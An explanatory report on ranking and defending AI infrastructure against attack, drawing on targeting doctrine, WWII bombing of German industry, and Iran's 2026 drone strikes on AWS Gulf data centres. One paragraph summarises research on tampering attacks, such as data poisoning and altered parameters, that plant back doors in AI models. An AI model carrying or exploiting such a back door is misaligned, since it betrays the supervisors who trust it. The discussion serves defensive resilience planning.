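# Which AI infrastructure adversaries would attack, and how to design for resilience

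## What AI infrastructure consists of and how attackers rank targets

AI infrastructure is everything needed to build and run an AI system: chips, data centres, electricity, cooling, cables, control software, stored models and data, and the staff who keep it working. Private companies own most of it, and banks, shops and armed forces often share the same machines. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 and how the disruption spread to banking and consumer services. Since then, protecting such sites has been a problem for defence ministries as well as engineers.

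Adversaries cannot attack all AI infrastructure, and defenders cannot protect all of it equally, so both have to rank its parts. The ranking depends on what each part does, how long its owners would need to replace it, and what the attacker hopes to gain.

### The layers, and how long each takes to replace

Chip factories are the slowest layer to rebuild. C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (2026), told investors in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up production, for a total of three to five years. He also expected supply to stay very tight, which leaves little idle capacity to take over a lost factory's orders. When a factory stops, existing data centres keep running, but they lose its supply of chips for growth and spares. Users feel the shortage only months later.

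Finished chips go into racks inside data centres. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of an ordinary server rack, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute. When a data centre is destroyed, its work stops at once. The largest new sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The wait may be much shorter if the shell survives, since Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. That figure is for new American sites in peacetime and assumes the chips are available. An owner who has also lost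 the chips must wait behind other buyers for new ones.

Electricity comes from the grid, from power plants on the site, or from both, with diesel generators as backup. Once the backup runs out, everything in the building stops even though nothing in it is broken. Restoring a tripped line may take hours, while replacing a large transformer may take a year or more if the owner has to order one. Cooling matters nearly as much, because dense racks overheat without flowing liquid and operators must shut them down. Replacing a pump might take days, and replacing a set of large chillers might take months.

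A cut cable disconnects users from machines that are still running. Repairs on land usually take hours or days, but repairs at sea take longer. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) reports that crews needed 49 days after an earthquake off Taiwan broke many undersea cables in 2006. Control software consists of shared systems that assign work to machines, manage who may log in and help machines find each other. When it fails, working machines sit idle, sometimes in many buildings at once. Engineers can often restore it within hours because they don't need to buy anything.

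The trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, which the developer stores in files. If an attack destroys those files, recovery takes as long as loading another copy onto free machines. If no other copy exists, the developer must train the model again, which can take months. The last component is skilled staff. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how countries compete over AI and treats such staff as something a country can create, but only with a delay and at high cost.

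### Training and inference

Training builds a model by running a very large number of chips together on one job for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Clancy and Naugle describe training as a long, steady load, usually in dedicated facilities, and inference as a variable load across a mixture of hardware.

Interrupting training delays the next model, but customers don't notice that day. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so they lose only the work done since the last one and the time it takes to find another cluster of the right size. The search could be the larger loss. Epoch AI expected companies to keep training each model mostly at a single site for another two years, partly because linking several sites adds points of failure.

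If an attack interrupts inference, users lose the service in seconds, but the operator may be able to send their requests to another site, even on another continent. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model needed roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words. Distance therefore matters little, and rerouting depends on whether the other site has free chips, a copy of the weights, and permission to handle the data.

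Copied weights survive the loss of a building, but chips do not, because a company can keep the same file in five places for very little money, whereas each chip exists once. Emily Harding of CSIS says of cloud services generally that data can be moved but data centres cannot. The copies have to be made before the building is lost. According to Rough, about 3.6 million websites went down when equipment failure started a fire at a French data centre in 2021.

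A developer that lost every copy of a model but still had its staff, code, data and chips could repeat the final training run without repeating the research, which might limit the damage. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs use only a small part of developers' research compute (computing capacity). For the Chinese developer MiniMax, the share is about 12%, excluding its video models, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. Most of the rest goes to experiments.

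### Disabling a system and subverting it

Instead of stopping a system, an attacker may want to keep it running in order to steal from it or change what it does, which is called subversion. Rough gives an example of each kind of attack. In 2024 Ukrainian hackers, working with the country's security service, took down a Russian data centre and destroyed 300 terabytes of data. In 2016 North Korean hackers broke into South Korea's central military data centre and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files. The Russian operator's customers knew about their loss because their services failed, but theft need not interrupt any service, so its victims may not notice it.

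Attackers can steal an AI model's weights or sabotage a system long before it is switched on. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), a study of threats to the people who supervise AI systems, lists poisoning training data and directly changing a model's parameters among tampering attacks. Either can plant a back door, a hidden behaviour that the attacker triggers later, and supervisors may keep trusting a system they no longer understand. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, reports that many organisations reuse the same models and components, and that a compromised component is substantially harder to detect once it is inside a working system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) covers weaknesses in models, data, software infrastructure, the run-time environment and hardware.

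Defenders need to distinguish between these attacks because protecting against one can increase exposure to another. Spare copies are the best protection against destruction, but each is another copy that can be stolen. Restoring a corrupted model from backup may also restore the corruption.

### Target system analysis

Armed forces have a formal method for deciding which parts of a system matter. The American version is in *Joint Publication 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine on targeting. It defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary, and bases the target's importance on what engaging it would contribute to the commander's objective, rather than on its size or cost. According to the doctrine, a target's "real importance lies in its relationship to other targets" in the same system.

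Analysts put this into practice through target system analysis. They pick the enemy systems relevant to the objective, such as air defence or fuel supply, then divide each one into components, individual targets and their elements. Several of their measures concern time or slack, and these apply rather well to AI.

Depth is the time between a disruption and a measurable fall in the system's output. A chip factory has great depth, which gives its customers months to ration the chips they have, while electricity has almost none once the backup runs out. Recuperation is the time and cost of restoring the function. Cushion is how much disruption a target can absorb while still working, and reserves are the stocks that cover a gap in supply. Mobility is the time needed to move a function to another location. A data centre can hardly be moved, but operators may be able to move the work inside it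 within minutes, and the attacker cares about the work. Economists and wartime planners use the term "substitution" for the broader practice of replacing or reassigning lost inputs.

A commander can ask for effects ranging from delaying or destroying a target to corrupting or usurping it, so the same planning process covers subversion.

Pinnix, a US Air Force intelligence officer, writes in *Specialized Analytic and Targeting Study* (2021) that a full analysis with this method usually takes one to two years, though his colleagues finished a shorter version in about four months. The largest AI sites are now built in roughly the time a full analysis takes, so an attacker's analysis could be out of date by the time it is finished. A defender's map of dependencies will become outdated just as fast.

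### The six CARVER factors

A quicker tool is CARVER, which, Pinnix writes, dates from the Vietnam War and remains the prevailing method among US special operations forces. The name is an acronym. In the US Army's *Target Analysis Process* the factors are, in substance:

- Criticality: how much the target's loss would affect military, political or economic operations.
- Accessibility: whether the attacker can reach it.
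- Recuperability: how long its owners would need to replace, repair or bypass it.
- Vulnerability: whether the attacker has the means and skill to succeed.
- Effect: the wider consequences, including psychological and social ones, whether the attacker wants them or not.
- Recognizability: how easily the attacker can identify it.

Each of these can change with the circumstances, even if the object stays the same. In the US Army's example of a railway, if the enemy has few locomotives, its bridges may matter less as targets, and the attacker may want them intact for its own troops.

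Defenders use the same six factors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the method in its *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009) to help food companies find their own weak points. Sandia National Laboratories' *A safer food supply* describes a computerised version for firms with no experience of risk assessment. The FDA asks users to write down which attacker they have in mind, and what that attacker wants, before they score anything. Its scales assume terrorists who seek mass deaths, and the agency warns that this assumption strongly affects the scores. The FDA also adds a seventh factor, shock, which covers symbolic and psychological impact.

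Users add up the scores, which can mislead because a high score for recognizability can make up for a low one for recuperability. If the owners can restore a function in minutes, it hardly matters how easy the building is to find. The scales are also coarse. The FDA's top band for recovery begins at one year, so a chip factory that takes four years to replace would get the same score as a building that takes fourteen months. For AI infrastructure, it seems better to record the actual recovery time than to convert it to a score.

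### Three aims and two imaginary assets

Attackers with military aims pick the targets whose loss would most reduce the enemy's ability to fight within the time that matters. Those with economic aims pick the targets whose loss would most reduce the enemy's output or wealth over time. Those with coercive aims pick whatever would hurt or frighten the enemy most, in order to change its decisions.

One strike can serve more than one of these purposes. In March 2026 a strike hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran that held salary data for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guard. It disrupted military pay and, according to one press report that CSIS cites, knocked out online banking. Many commercial sites do nothing for any army, and attackers can rank targets because sites differ in this way. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) therefore overgeneralises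 when it says that the boundary between civilian computing and military command has "effectively vanished" because Pentagon networks use the same commercial power and servers as industry.

In an invented example, a small site runs a model that helps military analysts sort 10,000 reconnaissance images a day. Losing it would cost the wider economy $200,000 a day. Repairs would take 20 days, and the work cannot move because no other site has clearance for it. A large commercial zone serves banks, shops and hauliers, and also handles 500 military images a day. Losing it would cost the wider economy $40 million a day. Repairs would take 30 days, but its customers could move everything elsewhere in 10.

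A rough estimate of the damage is

loss = v × min(R, M, H)

where v is the harm per day by the attacker's own measure, R the repair time, M the time needed to move the work, and H the period the attacker cares about. Let H be 14 days for an attacker with a military aim, who expects a short campaign, and a year for one with an economic aim.

| Attacker's aim | Small site | Commercial zone | Ranks first |
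|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 10,000 × 14 = 140,000 images | 500 × 10 = 5,000 images | Small site |
| Economic | $0.2m × 20 = $4m | $40m × 10 = $400m | Commercial zone |
| Military, if the analysts' work can move within an hour | 10,000 × 1/24 ≈ 417 images | 500 × 10 = 5,000 images | Commercial zone |

The ranking reverses when the aim changes from military to economic. It also reverses under the military aim if the analysts can move to another site, which cuts the small site's value from 28 times that of the zone to a twelfth of it. The defender achieves this without adding walls or air defences, by arranging a second site with clearance, spare chips, a copy of the weights and a working login system. The defender has presumably also rehearsed the move, since one planned to take an hour can take a week.

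The formula is crude because it treats every day of an outage as equally harmful, when a bank's third day offline is probably worse than its first. It also assumes that the attack does not affect the second site, but a clever attacker would look for whatever the two sites share. It does not cover coercion, where the attacker cares about public alarm, or espionage, where the small site might rank first because it is still running. The Gulf strikes raise the separate question of whether anyone may lawfully strike either asset.

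### Kinds of adversary

A state at war best fits the military row of the table, with a horizon of days or weeks, but its motives are rarely only military. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, give three reasons such a state might attack data centres: to impose costs, signal resolve and disrupt military operations. They interpret Iran's strikes as punishing American companies and their regional customers while threatening further attacks.

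A state preparing for war gains more from quiet access it can use later than from open damage, which would reveal its intentions and prompt the victim to make repairs and disperse its infrastructure. This kind of preparation is routine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct that targeting begin before hostilities, and regional commands keep databases of possible targets in peacetime.

A rival in AI development wants to slow the other side's progress or share in it without paying. It is therefore more interested in chips, training sites, staff and model weights than in whichever service is busiest today. Clancy and Naugle map the inputs that one country can try to build up while another tries to degrade them: accelerators (AI chips), electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. Much of the pressure they describe involves no explosives. For instance, a rival could amplify local anger at new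 data centres and at the power and water projects that supply them. Their model is qualitative, so it identifies possible interventions but doesn't show which would have the largest effect.

Non-state groups usually lack the means for a long campaign against an industry, and may not want one. Vogt and Kollars expect terrorist groups to see data centres as symbols of the West, though they cite no attack of that kind. If they are right, the usual ranking by output and recovery time is a poor guide to what such a group would attack. The group might choose a half-empty building with a famous company's name on it over a far more important but anonymous one, and a defender who relied only on that ranking would have protected the wrong building.

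## The bombing of German industry, 1943–45

In 1943 the American and British air forces tried to cripple Germany's war economy by destroying a few inputs they thought it could not do without. Historians know an unusual amount about the results, because Allied investigators followed the armies into Germany, collected factory records and questioned the officials who had run production. The attack on ball bearings had almost no effect on German war production, but later attacks on synthetic oil and the railways did enormous damage.

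### Why the planners chose ball bearings

The Committee of Operations Analysts, a group of officers, officials and civilians that included a banker and a historian, drew up the American list of targets. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, the committee had no specialist in industrial engineering or management. It still asked sensible questions about how much of each product Germany needed at a minimum, how much it could make, what stocks and substitutes it had, and how long a loss would take to weaken the front line. Air force analysts already knew that economies have slack. American railway experts had told them that the country's railways had no spare capacity, but after closer study the analysts estimated that the United States could lose almost a third of its railway capacity without harming its war effort.

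Ball bearings reduce friction between moving parts, and tanks, aircraft and guns all need them. The committee ranked them second as a target, behind the aircraft industry. Plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of all Axis bearings, and bombers from England could reach them. The committee believed that German firms had no stockpile of bearings and could not practicably build one, so it expected bombing to have its first effects within about a month. The US Eighth Air Force's *Plan for the Build-up and Employment of the Bomber Offensive* (1943) proposed to eliminate 76% of German bearing production and forecast "immediate and critical repercussions" for nearly all modern weapons.

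The Economic Objectives Unit, a group of American economists in London, was more cautious. According to Rostow's *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, it estimated that, even on optimistic assumptions, German front-line fighter strength would take five months to halve after bearing production ended, and tank strength would take nine. The unit also thought Germany would almost surely protect fighter production from a bearing shortage, so it foresaw part of what happened.

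Arthur Harris, who ran Britain's bomber force, did not want to take part in the scheme. He dismissed bearings and similar bottlenecks as "panacea targets", the air-power writer John T. Correll reports, and kept bombing cities.

### The raids on Schweinfurt

The American plan called for at least 300 bombers on any deep raid. On 17 August 1943 only 200 attacked Schweinfurt, and the Americans lost 36 of them. On 14 October they sent 228, beyond the range of their fighter escort, and lost 62 (27%), with another 138 damaged. No air force could sustain such losses, and the Americans suspended deep raids without escort and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

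These figures come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which the Secretary of War set up. In September 1943 Schweinfurt's output was 35% of its level before the first raid. If the town made half of Germany's bearings, the country had lost about a third of its supply. That was a serious loss, but less than half the loss the plan called for.

In those four months, the German government appointed an official with unlimited priority for men and materials. Firms drew on substantial stocks, which the American committee had thought did not exist. Designers changed equipment to take other types of bearing, and managers began to disperse production. The bombs had also damaged the machine tools much less than the buildings around them. Despite further raids, output was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found "no evidence"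 of a measurable effect on essential war production.

### Olson's explanation

Destroying a factory is a tactical success, but it is a strategic success only if it reduces the enemy's fighting power. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1962 that it usually does not, because the enemy finds substitutes for what it has lost. The economic historian Mark Harrison summarises Olson's argument in a column for VoxEU.

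Before the raids, German industry used ball bearings in many machines where plain bearings would have done. When supply fell, manufacturers fitted plain bearings in those machines and kept the ball bearings for the much smaller range of uses that needed them. This gave the authorities time to rebuild bearing capacity at scattered sites that were harder to bomb. The labour and capital came from less important work, so the economy lost some other output but kept up weapons production.

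Olson therefore objected to choosing targets with input-output models of the kind that the economist Wassily Leontief developed, because they assume that each product needs its inputs in fixed proportions. In the simplest version, output is

Q = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …)

where x is the available amount of each input and a is the fixed amount that one unit of output requires. Suppose that an aircraft needs 1,000 ball bearings and that a country has 100,000 a month for aircraft, enough for 100. Destroy half the bearings and the model gives 50 aircraft, whatever else the country has in abundance. But if engineers can fit plain bearings in 400 places on each aircraft, it needs only 600 ball bearings, and 50,000 are enough for 83. If the government then takes 10,000 more from civilian machinery, production is back to 100. (The numbers are invented.) The model predicts disaster only because it rules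 out both adjustments in advance.

This criticism applies more to the 1943 forecasts than to the planners' method. The committee considered stocks and substitutes but misjudged them, partly because it assumed that German industry worked much like American industry. Even a better model would have produced wrong forecasts if it had relied on the same mistaken assumption about stocks.

Workers also moved into war production. In American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, a director of the postwar survey, recalls that the great raids on Hamburg made workers from banks, restaurants and shops available to the shipyards and submarine pens. Olson later extended the argument to food in blockaded Britain, where imports fell by half between the first months of the war and 1942 but calories per person stayed almost constant. In his view, a commodity is essential only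 for some of its uses.

The best figures on how Germany shifted most of the lost output onto civilians come from a British survey reported in Harrison (2020), *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*. The survey compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing, from April 1943 to June 1944. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the others, but war production fell only 6% short, and the gap narrowed over time.

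German sources estimated that dispersing aircraft factories reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between mid-1943 and early 1944. Dispersal also made the plants more dependent on trains. In *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, Jurgen Brauer and Hubert van Tuyll conclude that bombing at best delayed aircraft production, but add that delays can be crucial.

### Oil and the railways

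Germany had little crude oil of its own and made most of its fuel from coal, in 13 large synthetic plants and a few smaller ones. American bombers began to attack the plants in May 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that their output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Production of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

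Repairs were as energetic as at Schweinfurt, with up to 350,000 men at work, but this time the bombers kept returning. They first hit Leuna, the largest plant, on 12 May. Several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days, and the bombers attacked again on 28 May. Over 22 attacks, they dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on Leuna, about 50% more than the 12,000 tons dropped in all the raids on the bearing plants. Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Harrison's 2020 paper says the Allies never undertook the repeated bombing that could have stopped the rebuilding, which is hard to reconcile with the 22 attacks on Leuna. His VoxEU column says the opposite, that repeated bombing pushed fuel supply permanently below consumption.

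Oil was also harder to replace. Synthetic fuel was already a substitute for imports, and Germany lost its Romanian supply in August 1944, when Soviet forces occupied the oilfields. The synthetic fuel plants were vast and hard to split into smaller sites. Stocks covered the gap for about six months and then ran out. In December 1944 the German army attacked in the Ardennes with too little fuel, counting on capturing Allied supplies, and many of its tanks ran out. Early in 1945 another 1,200 tanks, massed to stop the Soviet advance at the Vistula, could not move for lack of fuel.

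These attacks did more damage than the planners had foreseen, because the synthetic oil plants were also by far the largest producers of nitrogen, which Germany needed for explosives and fertiliser. The American committee had studied oil and nitrogen separately and given nitrogen a low priority. As supplies fell, the government diverted nitrogen from farms to munitions factories. By the end of 1944 there was almost none left to divert, and factories were stretching the explosive in shells with rock salt.

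In September 1944, Allied aircraft intensified their attacks on railway yards, bridges, lines, trains and canals across western Germany. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in mid-August to 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 by early March 1945. The British survey found that traffic fell in the 23 railway districts that the Allies had bombed but not in the other eight. Arms production fell a month or two after traffic did. Harrison warns that the evidence linking the two declines is ten monthly figures from a time when everything in Germany was collapsing, but he accepts that the railway campaign disrupted production more than anything else did.

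He argues that substitution depended on trains and barges. If bombs closed one factory, the railway could bring parts from another, and if one bridge fell, trains could take another route. When bombers cut the network in many places at once, coal could not reach the factories and parts could not reach the assembly lines, so spare capacity elsewhere in Germany was of little use. Submarines had much the same effect on Japan by sinking the ships that connected its empire.

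The planners were probably right not to attack the railways in 1943. The American committee had ranked transport ninth because no single target would be decisive and the attack would have to be widespread and sustained. The Allies could not mount such an attack at the time. They dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in all of 1943, compared with 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944.

That difference also makes Schweinfurt a weaker test of Olson's theory than it seems. Bearings were easier to replace than fuel, and easier than Allied planners had expected, but the attack on them was also lighter and stopped for four months. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, thought attacks on bearings could have been decisive. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces answers in which he says that attacks on the chemical industry alone would have left Germany defenceless,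 and names ball bearings and power stations as targets of the same kind. He was speculating after Germany's defeat about a campaign the Allies never fought, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey supports him on electricity. The Allies had left the power stations alone partly because they believed the grid could make up for local losses, and the Survey found that it could not.

### Economic warfare and combat

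Harrison defines economic warfare as attacking the supply chains that produce an enemy's fighting power, rather than the fighting power itself. He finds no case in the two world wars where it made battle unnecessary, as its advocates often hoped it would. He concludes that economic warfare and battle made each other more effective. The bombers could not attack transport across Germany until Allied fighters had beaten the German air force. The fuel shortage did its worst damage because Germany had to move its tanks while fighting large armies on two fronts.

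Apart from its effect on production, the air campaign helped the Allied armies by diverting German weapons and aircraft to air defence. Speer recalled that air defence in 1944 took between a fifth and a half of German output of several kinds of weapons and equipment. From September 1943, Germany kept more aircraft in the west and over its own territory than on the eastern front. Harrison counts this as a real gain for the Allies, though it came with heavy losses of roughly 40,000 aircraft on each side.

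He also argues that economic warfare is pointless if the war will probably end before the production cycle does, which is the time a country needs to turn resources into forces in the field. General Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, applied the same reasoning in March 1944. He turned down the plan to bomb oil, according to Rostow, because nobody could guarantee an effect on German strength in the west within 30 days of the Normandy landings.

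By the same reasoning, a chip factory is a poor target in a short war, because users feel its loss only months later. The reasoning does not apply to a data centre that is already running a model for an army, because destroying it is closer to combat than to economic warfare.

### An example with essential uses

Suppose that a cloud provider has 100 units of compute. Essential military work takes 40 and other customers use the remaining 60. If any work can run on any machine and the military work goes first, then

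essential work served = min(E, C − L)

where E is the essential demand, C the original capacity and L the loss. An attack that destroys 50 units leaves 50. The military work still gets its 40, and the other customers drop from 60 units to 10. The attack has displaced half of all use without touching the military work, though an attacker with an economic aim might be delighted. If the attack destroys 70 units, 30 are left for work that needs 40, and the essential work falls by a quarter. Up to a loss of 60, the military customer notices nothing.

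German nitrogen followed this pattern. In the 1943–44 crop year, farming took 54% of supply and other uses took 46%. By the end of 1944, monthly output had fallen from about 75,000 tons to 20,000, or 27% of the earlier level. That was too little for the other uses, even with nothing going to farms.

The calculation fails when work cannot move to another site. Suppose that 15 of the 40 military units must run in one secure building. An attacker who destroys that building removes 15% of the provider's capacity but 37.5% of the essential work, which is worse for the army than losing 70 interchangeable units. Work may be confined in this way for secrecy, or because a law keeps certain data inside a country. Some work cannot move because a distant site would respond too slowly, or because the army cannot wait while engineers start the model elsewhere. Other work may depend on special hardware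 that the remaining sites don't have.

Somebody also has to decide who loses service. The German government could order nitrogen to be taken from farmers. A cloud provider has contracts with its other customers, some of whom may be hospitals or payment systems. Calling them "inessential" in this example only means that the army can do without them. If the contracts and the law don't settle in advance who loses service, the spare 60 units may not be available when the army needs them.

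### Questions to ask of any AI input

The campaign suggests four questions for anyone who is trying to work out how much the loss of a particular input would matter.

1. How many inessential uses does it have? A general-purpose cloud region has plenty, so its operator can ration. A cluster that runs nothing but urgent military work has almost none, and every lost machine counts.
2. What can replace it? Older chips may run a smaller model well enough, and export controls on advanced chips are now testing how far a whole country can get that way. The links and login systems that let work move between sites need particular care, because, like the German railways, they make other substitutions possible.
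3. How fast can its owners rebuild it? They should count the parts that would survive as well as those that would not. At Schweinfurt the machine tools mattered more than the roofs. In a data centre the chips may matter more than the building.
4. Can the attacker repeat the attack? A ten-day repair is a good result after a single strike and a poor one if the bombers return every fortnight. An attacker with few missiles may manage only one strike, and a software flaw may stop working once engineers have found and fixed it.

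## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres, 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented military operation to target commercial data centres deliberately. Six months later AWS told customers that it could not recover some of their data. AWS engineers recorded the failures hour by hour, but Iran's reasons are harder to establish because no public evidence shows what the data centres were running.

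### The strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Its targets included airports, hotels, and oil and gas sites as well as military bases, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

AWS's public status log (2026) gives the best timeline. At about 4.30 p.m. local time on Sunday 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in the UAE and started a fire. About seventeen hours later, on Monday morning, a second UAE site and a site in Bahrain failed within minutes of each other. Early on Tuesday, Gulf time, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit both UAE sites and that another had landed near the Bahrain site.

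Other accounts place these events closer together in time. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, puts both UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the strikes simultaneous. The log records when services failed, which may not be exactly when the drones arrived. But on the evening of 1 March AWS still described the second UAE site as working normally, so Iran had probably not hit it yet.

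The delay mattered to customers because on Sunday AWS advised them to start replacement machines at its other UAE sites or in another part of the world. Either choice would have been fine after an ordinary fire, but an attack on one site makes an attack on nearby sites more likely. A customer who moved to the wrong UAE site on Sunday lost service again on Monday.

Sources disagree about whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, while UNIDIR counts all three sites as targets. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency called the Bahrain attack deliberate. Both accounts could be true if Iran aimed at the site and the drone missed, but Iran had an obvious reason to present an accident as a success. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the UAE sites,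 because its strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is hard to miss.

*Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that drones struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in April, when AWS lost a second site and its whole Bahrain operation went offline. Cruise missiles followed, and Iranian state media then called the data centre "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. An Oracle site in Dubai was also damaged later in the war. Iran was able to strike again before the owner had finished repairs, which the Allies failed to do at Schweinfurt in 1943.

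### How the damage spread

AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting. At the first site, firefighters cut off the mains and the backup generators while they worked, and AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power. Backup generators cannot keep a data centre running when the building is unsafe to power.

Repairs went slowly because AWS had to fix the buildings, cooling and power systems, coordinate with local authorities, and make sure its staff could work safely in a country under attack. Engineers could check whether the stored data had survived only after this was done.

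AWS's recovery estimates grew steadily longer. On Sunday it expected recovery to take several hours, and on Monday at least a day. On 30 April it said several months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that AWS still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted. The early estimates were presumably honest guesses based on ordinary power failures. A customer who waited because of them would have lost time it needed to move out of the region.

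### Losing two zones out of three

Cloud companies group their data centres into geographic regions. Each region contains several availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. Customers can spread their work across the zones so that it keeps running if one fails. The UAE region had three zones, and the strikes disabled two.

AWS designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and S3 kept working normally when the first zone failed on Sunday. When a second zone failed on Monday, customers could no longer reliably store or retrieve files.

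Many databases have a similar limit. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) is the incident log of MongoDB, which runs customers' databases on AWS machines. A MongoDB database normally accepts changes only while most of its copies can reach each other, because copies cut off from one another might record conflicting changes. A database with one copy in each of three zones can lose one zone and still have a majority. If it loses two, the remaining copy can't accept changes, even if it is intact. MongoDB therefore suggested that customers add copies in another region to restore the majority.

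A simple calculation shows why engineers had thought one spare zone was enough. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance of being out of action at a given moment, and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least two are out together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. Now add a 1% chance that an enemy is attacking the region and has disabled two zones. The total rises to about 1.03%, roughly 35 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the attack. (The percentages are invented.) Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Making each zone more reliable would barely change the result.

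Machines already running in the surviving UAE zone mostly kept going, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. On Sunday, when only one zone was down, some requests to view or change network settings had already failed across the region, and customers moving into the two remaining zones had to wait longer for some types of machine.

The Record reported that roughly 60 services were disrupted. Many of them depended on S3 and DynamoDB, a database service, so AWS worked on those two first. The web page customers use to control their machines also failed when they needed it to move their work elsewhere. AWS's log lists two AI services as disrupted in both the UAE and Bahrain: Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and train them.

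AWS's engineers restored some service without repairing any buildings. By Tuesday they had changed S3's software so that customers could save and retrieve new files. Many older files were still in the damaged zones, and software changes could not restore access to them.

### The data that AWS could not restore

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore any data stored only in its Bahrain region, where the damage had spread across several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". In the UAE, customers permanently lost data they had kept only in the first zone that Iran hit. AWS continued to work on the other two zones.

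On 2 March, when only one zone in Bahrain was down, AWS began urging customers to copy their data out of the region. AWS says most had moved before the region went offline. By 1 April, MongoDB was telling its customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain. Customers with copies in other regions might have noticed little or no disruption.

In the formula from the first section, the damage depends on the repair time or the time needed to move the work, whichever is shorter. A firm with a recent copy of its data in Europe might have moved its work in a day or two. Data with no copy elsewhere could not be moved and was never restored. A bank that had adapted an AI model to its own records and kept the only copies of both in Bahrain would have lost both.

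TeleGeography says customers are responsible for their own remote backups. Some had presumably never arranged any, and laws that keep certain data inside a country could have discouraged others from doing so. A country with all its copies at home can lose them all in one war, though governments often defend such laws as a way to keep control of important data. RUSI contrasts this with Estonia, which keeps copies of essential government data in a "data embassy" abroad. RUSI also notes that relying on the big American cloud firms for this kind of protection carries a risk, because an enemy may attack their sites for being American.

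In mid-November AWS's log still listed both regions as disrupted. The company had promised news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027.

### Iran's lists of targets

Iran widened the threat after the first strikes. On 11 March Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian news agency, published a list of dozens of sites in the region under the heading "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", The Intercept reports. RUSI says the list included both offices and data centres and covered Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia as well as AWS.

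Iran's Revolutionary Guard also issued a notice in March about 18 American technology and AI companies, including Cisco, HP and Intel. The notice declared businesses connected with them in the Middle East legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre still under construction.

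The lists are poor evidence of why Iran chose the AWS sites, because they appeared after the strikes. RUSI also says that a junior commander, rather than the national leadership, might have ordered the strikes. If so, Tehran may have come up with its explanations afterwards.

### Did the strikes hurt American forces?

Iranian state television said the strikes concerned the data centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment.

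The claim is plausible as a general statement about AWS. Amazon is one of four companies that share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Several news organisations reported that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the attacks on Iran. Iranian military planners could reasonably have seen AWS as part of the American war effort.

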